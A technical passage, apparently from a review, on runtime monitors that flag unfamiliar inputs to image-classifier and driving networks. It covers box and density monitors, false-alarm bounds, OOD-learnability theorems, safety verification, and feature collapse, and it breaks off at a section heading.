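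Statisticians call such a box a nonparametric tolerance region. *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures* (2025) traces the idea to Wilks in 1942 and its extension to several dimensions to Wald in 1943. In Tukey's 1947 version, n vectors divide the space into n + 1 "statistically equivalent blocks". The total probability of any b blocks follows a beta distribution with parameters b and n + 1 − b, whose mean is b/(n + 1). Everything outside a box lies within 2d of these blocks, which gives the same bound as before.

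The beta distribution also shows how much the false alarm rate can vary from sample to sample. For the 40 MNIST neurons, at least 95% of samples of 6,000 images would give a box with a false alarm rate of no more than 1.6%. For the traffic signs, the corresponding limit is about 21%.

*Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (2008) notes that Tukey's method requires the statistician to choose the shape of the blocks before forming them. A single box meets this condition, but boxes around k-means clusters do not, because k-means chooses the clusters from the same vectors that the boxes enclose. A designer can avoid the problem by using half the images to choose the clusters and the other half to draw the boxes. With three clusters, the bound for the 40 MNIST neurons is then 8% instead of 4%.

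Box builders normally reuse the network's training images, which is a more serious problem. The argument from ranks applies to a fixed network, but training has fitted the weights to these same images. If their vectors are closer together than those of new images, a new image is more likely to fall outside the box than the bound allows. Henzinger and colleagues note that the monitor's data need not be the network's training data. Building the boxes from images not used in training makes the argument valid again. If the builder leaves out misclassified images, the bound applies only to new inputs that the network classifies correctly.

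### Bell curves and Chebyshev's inequality

A density monitor that accepts values within three standard deviations of each neuron's mean rejects 0.3% of familiar values if they follow a normal distribution. For any distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that it rejects at most 1/3², or 11%.

Some distributions reach this limit. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 for 8/9 of the inputs, 3 for 1/18 and −3 for the other 1/18. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so 11% of the values are three standard deviations from the mean. Real activations are unlikely to be distributed this way, but the designer has to show that they aren't before relying on the 0.3% figure.

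The difference matters more when a monitor requires all 40 neurons of a layer to be in range. If the bell curves are correct, the monitor rejects at most 11% of familiar inputs. Chebyshev's inequality allows 11.1% per neuron, which adds up to 444% and so guarantees nothing. With this inequality, matching the 1.3% that the box achieves with 6,000 images would require limits 55 standard deviations from the mean. The box's limits are typically less than 4 standard deviations away if the values follow a bell curve. Chebyshev's inequality requires such wide limits because it uses only the mean and variance, while the box uses the order of the values.

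A similar bound applies to the joint Gaussian. If M² is computed with the true mean and covariance matrix, this squared Mahalanobis distance averages exactly d, the number of neurons, over familiar inputs, whatever their distribution. At most a fraction d/t of those inputs can therefore reach a threshold t. For 40 neurons, a threshold of 56 rejects 5% of familiar inputs if the Gaussian is correct, but without that assumption the bound guarantees only that it rejects no more than about 71%. Both bounds also assume that the designer knows the true mean and variance, which in practice must be estimated.

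### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A designer can set the threshold by conformal calibration instead of relying on the fitted curve. The designer fits the density on one set of inputs, computes anomaly scores for m other familiar inputs, and ranks those scores from lowest to highest. For a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.

For example, suppose the target false-alarm rate is 10% and there are 19 held-out inputs, whose three highest scores are 5.1, 5.8 and 7.4. Position 18 of 19 is the second-highest score, so the threshold is 5.8. A new familiar input raises an alarm only if its score ranks in the top two of all 20. Each rank is equally likely, so the chance is 2/20, or 10%.

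This proof doesn't depend on how the density was fitted. A badly fitting bell curve gives the same bound on false alarms as a good flow, although it will probably detect fewer unfamiliar inputs. As with boxes, the bound holds on average over the choice of held-out inputs. With 999 held-out inputs and a target of 5%, the actual rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. The bound is also an average over classes, so one class may have many more false alarms than another unless each class gets its own threshold.

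In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a related use of calibration data in runtime verification. A network predicts how a system will move over the next few moments, and the calibration data help determine when those movements will meet a safety specification with a chosen probability.

Box monitors can use the same procedure. Their anomaly score can be the fraction γ by which a box must grow to include a vector, or the number of limits the vector breaks. With 999 held-out images and a target of 5%, the designer enlarges the boxes until 950 of the images are inside. *BAM* enlarges its boxes until they contain 95% of familiar vectors, which is close to this procedure if those vectors are held out.

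Conversely, a density monitor can satisfy Proposition 1 if its threshold is low enough to accept every training vector. Suppose the designer fits the density and then sets the threshold at the lowest density among n familiar vectors that were not used in the fit. This monitor has only one limit, so the chance of a false alarm on a new familiar vector is at most 1/(n + 1). For n = 6,000, this bound is 0.02%, compared with 1.3% for a box with 80 limits. Guarantees about false alarms are therefore a weak reason to prefer boxes.

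### When normal inputs change

All these bounds, including those for box limits, fail if the source of familiar inputs changes, because a new value is then no longer equally likely to take any rank. For example, suppose the anomaly scores of familiar inputs follow a standard bell curve, so that a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms. If a new camera raises every score by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 26%.

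*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that, on a laboratory race track, small differences from the training images, such as changes in light during the day, could cause too many false alarms. This happened even though the training images were good enough to build the perception system. Enlarging the accepted region with validation images did not solve the problem. Cheng gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate too high for autonomous driving.

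Video also causes difficulty because neighboring frames are nearly identical. If 6,000 frames come from ten drives, the effective sample size may be closer to ten than to 6,000, and a frame from an eleventh drive can't be treated as just another draw from the same source.

### Why there is no matching bound on misses

Ranks give no guarantee about unfamiliar inputs, because the designer has no sample of them. Any useful monitor accepts some vectors that were not in its training data, and the unfamiliar inputs could all produce such vectors. The detection rate would then be zero, even though the training data and the false alarm rate were unchanged.

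Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved formal impossibility theorems about this difficulty in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error that its class of detectors can achieve. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration, at a rate that depends only on the sample size. If all pairs are allowed, this is impossible for any class with at least two different detectors. One reason is that the sources can overlap, so the same vector may come from either.

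The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), also rules out learning for many classes of detector with a finite VC dimension, even when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can split into accepted and rejected ones in every possible way. It is 2d for single boxes in d dimensions and finite for ellipsoids, so the result applies to both approaches. The paper proves similar results for AUROC, so a better choice of threshold would not help.

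Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showing that detection is still not learnable when detectors can have any complexity and the required sample size can differ from case to case. Intuitively, unfamiliar inputs might all produce a single value that familiar inputs never produce, and a finite sample of familiar values cannot show which value that is. To catch it whatever it is, a monitor would have to reject every value outside the sample, and therefore nearly all new familiar inputs.

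If a share α of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). When α is 10%, this limit is 9%, while a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of 10%.

Guarantees on misses require assumptions about where unfamiliar vectors can lie. Suppose the designer knows that unfamiliar vectors are always more than a distance r from every vector that familiar inputs can produce. A monitor that accepts exactly the points within r of a training vector then has no misses, and its false alarm rate tends to zero as the data grow. But no fixed sample size guarantees a low false alarm rate in every case. If familiar vectors fall into 1,000 equally common groups that are far apart, a sample of 1,000 leaves about 37% of the groups unseen, and with 100,000 groups it leaves 99% unseen. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a sufficient sample size can be fixed in advance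 if the familiar vectors also lie in a region of known maximum width.

Similar results hold when the two sources do not overlap and one of them has a density that changes gradually, at no more than a known rate. If the familiar source has such a density, the algorithm estimates it and accepts the regions where it is high enough, much as a density monitor does. If the unfamiliar source does, the algorithm accepts small balls around the training vectors.

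A comparable assumption for boxes is that the familiar vectors of a class occupy a box, with some probability in every part of it, and that all unfamiliar vectors lie outside. The training box is then inside the true one, so the monitor flags every unfamiliar vector, and its average false alarm rate is at most 2d/(n + 1) for n training vectors in d dimensions. Real activation vectors don't satisfy this assumption, because they leave large parts of their boxes empty, and unfamiliar inputs can land there.

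The theorems describe worst cases, so they do not show that detectors fail in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favorable properties. A designer can test for such properties only on kinds of unfamiliar input that someone has already thought of.

### Proving the later layers safe

Boxes can also support guarantees about a network's output that do not depend on recognizing unfamiliar inputs. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends sharply to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

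Such a proof faces two obstacles. Nobody can write "the road bends sharply to the right" as a formula about pixels, and the network is too large for a verifier to analyze as a whole. For the first, they trained a small additional network h that reads the activations of a late layer and outputs 1 if the road bends to the right. For the second, they analyzed only the layers after that point, which compute a function F of the activation vector v. The verifier then searches for a counterexample:

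Is there a v with lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every neuron i, such that h(v) = 1 and F(v) is unsafe?

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of a box around the training vectors. If the verifier finds no such v, the network is safe for every vector that is inside the box and that h recognizes as a right bend. The proof assumes that vectors are inside the box, so while the system is running, a monitor checks each new vector and warns if it is outside. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

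In the earlier worked example, the box was [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. Suppose the next layer computes a steering value y = v₁ − v₂, and anything above 0.1 is unsafe. The largest y in the box is 0.52 − 0.45 = 0.07, so the network is safe for every vector the monitor accepts. The vector (0.6, 0.4) would give an unsafe value of 0.2, but it lies outside the box, so the monitor would raise an alarm.

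This guarantee also covers unfamiliar inputs. If an unfamiliar image produces a vector inside the box, the monitor raises no alarm, but y still cannot exceed 0.1. A change in the source of familiar inputs may cause more alarms but does not invalidate the proof. However, the guarantee covers only the unsafe outputs the engineer specified, and a steering value below 0.1 may still be wrong for the road ahead.

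The verifier needs a bounded region because, if activations may take any value, some values will usually make the network produce an unsafe output. Cheng and colleagues considered starting from all possible pixel values instead, but this always produced counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic, such as images without texture. Boxes are also convenient because their limits are linear inequalities. Combined with ReLU layers, these form a mixed-integer linear program, which existing solvers can solve exactly.

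Many density monitors are less suitable for verification. A per-neuron Gaussian monitor that tolerates a few atypical values accepts an unbounded region. With a flow, the verifier would have to analyze the flow as well as the network. The ellipsoid of a joint Gaussian is bounded, so the verifier could use a box around it. But for 40 neurons and a threshold of 56, that box would extend 7.5 standard deviations from the mean in each direction, about twice as far as a typical training box.

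Even the training boxes were often too large for a useful proof. Suppose the unsafe steering values in the example begin at 0.05 instead of 0.1. The proof then fails because the box contains the corner (0.52, 0.45), although v₁ − v₂ never exceeds 0.04 in the training data. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighboring neurons as well. With the additional limit v₁ − v₂ ≤ 0.04, the proof succeeds. For 40 neurons, recording these differences adds 78 limits to the box's 80, while a full octagon has 3,200.

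The researchers proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far to the left on a right bend, as long as the activation vector stays within the recorded limits. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there, and they suspected that the network itself was the main reason. The additional network did barely better than chance at recognizing other conditions, such as traffic in the neighboring lanes. Late layers may have discarded this information because the steering task doesn't need it.

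The proof also depends on how well h recognizes the condition. If 2% of all images show a right bend that h overlooks, the guarantee covers only the other 98%. The 98% is a statistical estimate, so this part of the argument does depend on the images encountered in use resembling those in the test. The training data came from one segment of a German highway, so assuming the same error rate on other roads would be risky.

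### Allowing for small disturbances

To reduce the false alarms on the race track, Cheng allowed for small disturbances while building the monitor. For each training image, the program computes a range for each neuron instead of a single value. This range contains every value the neuron could take if each entry of the input changed by at most Δ. The box then encloses all these ranges.

If each input to a neuron with weights wⱼ changes by at most Δ, the pre-activation moves by at most Δ · Σⱼ|wⱼ|. The two neurons of the worked example have weights −0.2 and 0.8, and 0.3 and 0.6. With Δ = 0.05, the first can move by 0.05 and the second by 0.045, so the box grows from [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] to [0.25, 0.57] × [0.405, 0.555]. The input (0.46, 0.46), which is within Δ of the training input (0.5, 0.5) in each coordinate, produces the vector (0.276, 0.414), which the original box rejects and the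 larger one accepts.

If the monitor raises an alarm, every training input used to build it differs from the new input by more than Δ in at least one entry. This guarantee requires no assumption about distributions. The same method works for on/off patterns. If a neuron's range includes values on both sides of the threshold, the monitor accepts either bit for that neuron.

In the laboratory test, the best ordinary monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.62%, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. The detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. Cheng also found monitors that raised no false alarms but gave few warnings, so a low false alarm rate alone doesn't show that a monitor is good.

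The computed ranges can become very wide in deep networks. If a neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, its range can be ten times as wide as each input's range, and after three such layers it can be 1,000 times as wide. Cheng's method can therefore apply the disturbance at a later layer instead of at the pixels, but the guarantee then concerns similarity at that layer. More precise shapes such as zonotopes give narrower ranges, but Cheng's implementation used boxes.

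Wider boxes also make safety proofs harder. In the steering example, the enlarged box contains the corner (0.57, 0.405), where y is 0.165, so the verifier can no longer prove that y stays below 0.1.

### Passing a density through the network

Recent work in program analysis tries to track probabilities as well as ranges. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2024) starts from a distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. In one example, two inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and two neurons each compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). A range analysis shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 6. The probabilistic analysis shows that both are zero half the time and both are positive the other half.

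An analysis like this could estimate how often familiar inputs lead to an unsafe output, which a box cannot do. But it may miss an unsafe output if its approximation is too coarse, and its estimated probabilities depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. Zhang and Wiklicky describe the approach as addressing the average case and "not safe" in the sense of classical program analysis, which covers the worst case.

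The method is also far from practical use. To limit the number of cases, it divides the input space into a grid and treats each cell as one point. The MNIST experiment reduced each image to 16 blocks, each dark or bright, which still gives 65,536 cells. With two cells per neuron, a layer of 40 neurons would need about a trillion cells.

Their follow-up paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026), replaces the grid with fitted curves, k-means centers or Gaussian mixtures. A linear layer turns each Gaussian in a mixture into another Gaussian, so the number of components stays the same. But after a ReLU, the result is no longer a Gaussian mixture. The paper's examples have only one or two dimensions.

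## Unfamiliar inputs that each approach accepts

Neither approach can limit how many unfamiliar inputs it accepts without assuming something about where their vectors lie. Some of these assumptions matter for only one of the two approaches. But if a layer gives an unfamiliar input the same vector as a familiar one, every monitor of that layer misses it.

### Unfamiliar images with higher densities

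The best-known evidence that unfamiliar inputs can get high densities comes from densities fitted to image pixels, not to activations. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. Photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, got higher densities than the training images.

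They measured this in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of about 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The density of a typical house-number image is therefore about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of density model, and with flows trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. Averaging five flows did not correct it. However, a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities than house numbers.

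Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. Suppose a model fits a standard bell curve to each pixel value, and the unfamiliar images have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The log density of a value x is −x²/2 plus a constant. On average, x²/2 is 0.5 for familiar images and 0.125 for unfamiliar ones, so the log density of unfamiliar images is higher by 0.375 per pixel value. The full derivation, which is an approximation for flows that stretch the space equally everywhere, also predicts that graying an image raises its density, because graying moves the pixel values towards the middle. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this prediction.

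*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the problem to the coupling layers. In the earlier formula b′ = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a), a larger s raises the log density, but it also makes b′ large, which lowers the density unless t(a) cancels most of b · exp(s(a)). Maximizing the density therefore trains the layer to predict one half of the pixels from the other. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors whatever the picture shows, so a flow trained on clothing also predicted the missing pixels of digits accurately. Pictures with large patches of one color are the easiest to predict.

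The flows were flexible enough to separate the datasets, since they did so when Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained them to give high densities to one dataset and low densities to another. Ordinary training only rewards high densities on the training images, and many different density functions have the same values on those images but different values elsewhere.

If local pixel patterns are the cause, fitting the flow to a network's activations should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with 1,792-dimensional vectors from an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet. Flows fitted to the vectors of faces or house numbers detected the other datasets with an AUROC close to 100%. A flow fitted to CIFAR-10 vectors correctly gave house numbers lower densities on average, but its AUROC was only 73%. Flows fitted to tables of measurements also ranked familiar data above unfamiliar data, and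 *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the reversal as rare in such data.

Using activations reduces the problem, but fitting them better does not necessarily improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to activation vectors from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix. Detection steadily improved even though the Gaussians fit the familiar data less well.

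They give a one-dimensional example of how this can happen. Familiar values follow a bell curve with mean 0, and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true density of the familiar values ranks inputs as more unfamiliar the farther they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong density estimate, a bell curve centered far to the left of 0, ranks larger values as more unfamiliar and achieves 92.1%. It does better because the unfamiliar values are centered to the right of the familiar ones, and the density of familiar values contains no information about that.

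### The most probable point is never visited

A point can have a high density even if inputs rarely land near it. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the center, yet nearly all samples lie at a distance between 29.5 and 33.7 from it. The density at distance r is proportional to exp(−r²/2), while the volume of a thin shell at that distance is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹. Their product is largest at r = √999, or about 31.6. The density at the center is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at that distance, but there is almost no volume near the center.

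An activation vector at the center of the distribution would be very unusual, but a density cut-off accepts it before any other vector. A box also accepts it, because each neuron's value is average and so falls within the box's bounds. In the per-neuron Gaussian monitor, every neuron's vote is to accept it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose rejecting densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, their test computes

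ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. It rejects the batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold, which they set by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out familiar data. For a single vector from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, −log p typically varies by about 22 around its average. At the center it is 500 below the average, so the test rejects the center easily.

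For a joint Gaussian fitted to 40 neurons, the equivalent is a lower limit on the squared Mahalanobis distance. The monitor could accept values between 24.4 and 59.3 instead of all values below 56. Both ranges cover 95% of familiar vectors if the Gaussian is correct. However, in the SwinV2-B network described earlier, familiar images with short vectors tended to have small distances, so a lower limit could have rejected them.

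With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test rejected 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while rejecting only about 1% of familiar batches. It failed when the two sets had similar densities. Even with batches of 150, it rejected only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, another set of small object photographs. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave faces and CIFAR-10 images such similar densities that the test could not separate them at all. The test also judges batches, whereas a runtime monitor in a car has to judge each frame when it arrives. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are all familiar or all unfamiliar.

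*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains that a model can give simple images a very high density even though the region around them contains little probability. Such images have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning they can vary in only a few independent ways. The paper therefore adds a second threshold, on an estimate of this dimension, and reports much better detection than with density alone.

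Researchers still disagree about how far typicality explains the reversal. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a more general version of the test worked well, and concluded that the failure of a density threshold does not prove that the fitted density is wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the reversal to models of the wrong form, such as a single bell curve that peaks at a value the data rarely take. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists typicality, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations. Estimation error is unlikely to be the full explanation, since detection on the ResNet-50 vectors improved as the fit got worse.

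### Changing the scale can reverse the ranking

Even an exact density can rank inputs misleadingly, because its values depend on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) make this argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Let x be a neuron's value and z = f(x) the same value on another scale, where f is strictly increasing. As with flows, a short interval around x keeps its probability while its length is multiplied by f′(x), so

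p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / f′(x)

The density falls where f spreads values out and rises where f squeezes them together. For example, suppose a neuron's values lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so high values are the most common. A designer could record x² or x⁴ instead without losing any information.

| Recorded quantity | Density when x = 0.1 | Density when x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
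| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

A monitor of x rates 0.1 as more unusual than 0.9, but a monitor of x⁴ reverses that ranking. A monitor of x² rates every value as equally normal. The typicality test also fails for x², because every value's log density equals the average.

The designer can obtain any ranking this way. If s(x) is a desired score that never falls below some positive number, choosing f with f′(x) = p_X(x)/s(x) makes the new density equal to s(x). Le Lan and Dinh prove this for any number of dimensions by transforming one coordinate. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even a flow that maps familiar vectors to a perfect standard Gaussian is not guaranteed to map anomalies far from the Gaussian's center.

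Rescaling a single neuron does not affect which inputs a box accepts, but transformations that mix several neurons, like the one that exchanges two points, can change them.

One reply is that activations are not arbitrary coordinates, because training shapes a layer so that differences between its vectors reflect differences between classes. This is why monitors use activations instead of pixels. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the designer still needs some further reason to trust the coordinates, since even coordinates containing only relevant information can be rescaled to produce any ranking. Their theorems show that bad coordinates always exist, which rules out a general guarantee for density monitors. They don't show that a trained network's layers are bad coordinates, so whether a particular layer works has to be tested by experiment.

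They also recommend ratios of densities, which avoid the problem but require the designer to guess q, the density of unfamiliar inputs. Changing the scale divides both p and q by f′(x), so the ratio p/q stays the same.

### Gaps inside a box

A box has a different weakness in that it treats every vector inside it alike. Suppose each training image of a class activates exactly one of two neurons, with a value between 4 and 6, and leaves the other at 0. Some images activate the first neuron and the rest activate the second, so a single box runs from 0 to 6 on each. It therefore accepts (5, 5), (0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), although all three are far from every training vector. A score that counts the values outside the box's limits does not help, because all the values in these vectors are within the limits.

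The older on/off pattern monitor would have rejected all three if it required exact matches, since it would have stored only the patterns 10 and 01. A joint Gaussian rejects (5, 5) and (0, 0), which each have a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 75, but accepts (2.5, 2.5) because it is the mean. Using one box per group removes these particular gaps, but each smaller box may still contain others.

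Unfamiliar vectors can also lie among the training vectors without any visible gap. In the earlier example with 40 independent neurons and 1,000 training vectors, suppose the unfamiliar inputs have the same means as the familiar ones but half the standard deviation, as in the house-number explanation. The box rejects about 8% of familiar inputs but almost none of the unfamiliar ones. The Mahalanobis distance does no better, because its square averages 40 for familiar inputs and only 10 for unfamiliar ones.

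A nearest-neighbor monitor also accepts a vector at the center, because it is typically closer to its nearest training vector (a distance of about 4) than a familiar vector is (about 6). A lower limit on the Mahalanobis distance would flag these inputs, but there is no comparable limit to add to a box.

### When the network erases the difference

The failures described so far depend on how a monitor uses the activation vectors, but no monitor of a layer can distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one if both produce the same vector there. Checking the predicted class doesn't help, because the later layers compute it from that vector. Researchers use the term feature collapse when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same regions as familiar ones. Neural collapse, by contrast, concerns the spread of the training vectors within each class.

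In the earlier example of a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Li and colleagues estimated how much of this kind of error is unavoidable by training a linear classifier on activation vectors from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real monitor has no unfamiliar examples to train on. Even with vectors from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 95% for separating ImageNet images from images of other objects. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear monitor might find differences that a linear classifier misses.

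Often the vector still contains the difference, but irrelevant variation makes it hard to find. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. The best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer cannot simply choose them in advance.

Attackers can also craft inputs whose activations look normal, as in the tests by Gasimov described earlier.

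### Training against feature collapse

The usual remedy is to train the network so that different inputs keep different vectors. If h(x) is the activation vector for input x, the goal is

K₁ · d(x, y) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ K₂ · d(x, y)

for all inputs x and y, where d measures the distance between inputs and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents two different inputs from producing the same vector. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from moving the vector too far.

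Two design choices encourage this. Spectral normalization limits the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, then

‖(x + g(x)) − (y + g(y))‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ (1 − c) · ‖x − y‖

With c = 0.5, the layer keeps at least half of the distance between any two inputs. Ten such layers in a row could still shrink that distance by a factor of about 1,000.

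*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) combines this training with a simple density monitor. After training, it fits one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance matrix, to the vectors from the last convolutional layer. It then adds up the Gaussian densities, weighted by how common each class is, and treats a low total as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over 25 runs, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Wide-ResNet has residual connections, unlike VGG-16.

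| Network and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| Wide-ResNet, density | 96.08 | 90.94 | 90.62 |
| Wide-ResNet, density with spectral normalization | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| VGG-16, density | 89.25 | 86.55 | 86.78 |
| VGG-16, density with spectral normalization | 89.62 | 86.37 | 86.63 |

Softmax entropy measures how evenly the network's softmax output is spread over the classes. Replacing it with a density estimate improved every Wide-ResNet result, even without special training. Spectral normalization added another 1.8 points on house numbers but less than half a point on the other two sets. It made almost no difference to VGG-16, as expected if the method depends on residual connections. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those connections.

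The inequality does not fully explain these gains, because its lower bound is useful only if c, the limit for spectral normalization, is below 1. In an experiment with digits, Mukhoti and colleagues set c to 3, the value that worked best in cross-validation. The evidence for the remedy is therefore mainly test results, which were much weaker on harder images. On ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's usual thousand classes, the density scored 59.44% with a ResNet-50, compared with 50.65% for softmax entropy.

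An unfamiliar input's vector can also fall inside the accepted region even if it differs from every familiar input's vector. For example, a dog's vector can lie among the cats' vectors without matching any of them.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) extends spectral normalization to batch normalization, a rescaling step that can also stretch distances. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) relaxes the distance constraint and instead learns a set of prototype vectors, so its method also works for networks without residual connections. It reports better results than earlier methods that need only one pass through the network. Spectral normalization remains common, and the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still presents it as the way to prevent feature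 collapse.

Retraining may be unnecessary if an earlier layer still separates the inputs. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, choose that layer using two measurements on familiar data. The first is the variance within classes divided by the total variance, each summed over all neurons. They treat a layer as collapsed if this ratio is below 0.2. In the earlier example with class means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the ratio is 2/11, or 0.18, so the layer would narrowly count as collapsed. The second measurement is how accurately images can be classified by their nearest class mean.

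One density-based method selects the layer with the highest accuracy among those that have not collapsed, reduces its vectors to fewer dimensions and fits a probabilistic model to them. With this method, an ordinary VGG-16 performed as well as a ResNet18 trained with spectral normalization. The measurements of collapse and accuracy do not depend on the kind of monitor, so a designer could also use them to choose a layer for boxes.

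## Direct comparisons on small image classifiers

In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues introduced the per-neuron Gaussian monitor and tested whether it or the box monitor misses more on real images. They used the four datasets and two small network designs from the box paper. Both networks start with two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. The network for digits and clothing then has hidden layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons, while the network for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs has hidden layers of 240 and 84 neurons. As in the box paper, they trained each network on the first few classes of a dataset and treated the other classes as unfamiliar.

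### The 2021 contest

For each trained network, Hashemi and colleagues adjusted the Gaussian monitor's vote threshold until its false alarm rate was close to that of the boxes, then compared detection rates. With similar false alarm rates, neither monitor could achieve a higher detection rate simply by raising more alarms.

The Gaussian monitor mostly matched or beat the boxes, and it was clearly better on CIFAR-10. This surprised its inventors, since their monitor ignores how neurons vary together. They published the rates as curves. The detection axis runs from 86% to 98% for traffic signs but from 10% to 90% for CIFAR-10, which gives an idea of how much the difficulty varied. They also warned that both monitors sometimes had detection rates too low, or false alarm rates too high, for industrial use.

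The comparison does not separate the effect of the Gaussian monitor's typical ranges from the effect of its tolerance for a few atypical values. A box monitor that tolerated a few values outside its limits might have done just as well. The comparison also used only one group of settings for the boxes, taken from the original paper. A different τ or enlargement would have changed both of the boxes' error rates, possibly for the better.

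Hashemi and colleagues also tested how the choice of layers affects the Gaussian monitor on MNIST. Layers 5 to 8 in their numbering appear to be the four hidden layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons.

| Layers monitored | Reported false alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| 7 and 8 | 6.8% | 76.4% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 7.5% | 79.5% |
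| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 9.8% | 80.0% |

Layer 8, which has the fewest neurons, gave the best single-layer result. Adding layer 5 to the other three raised the detection rate by only half a point but the false alarm rate by 2.3 points. The inventors therefore recommend watching fewer layers to keep the monitor lightweight.

### Two definitions of a false alarm rate

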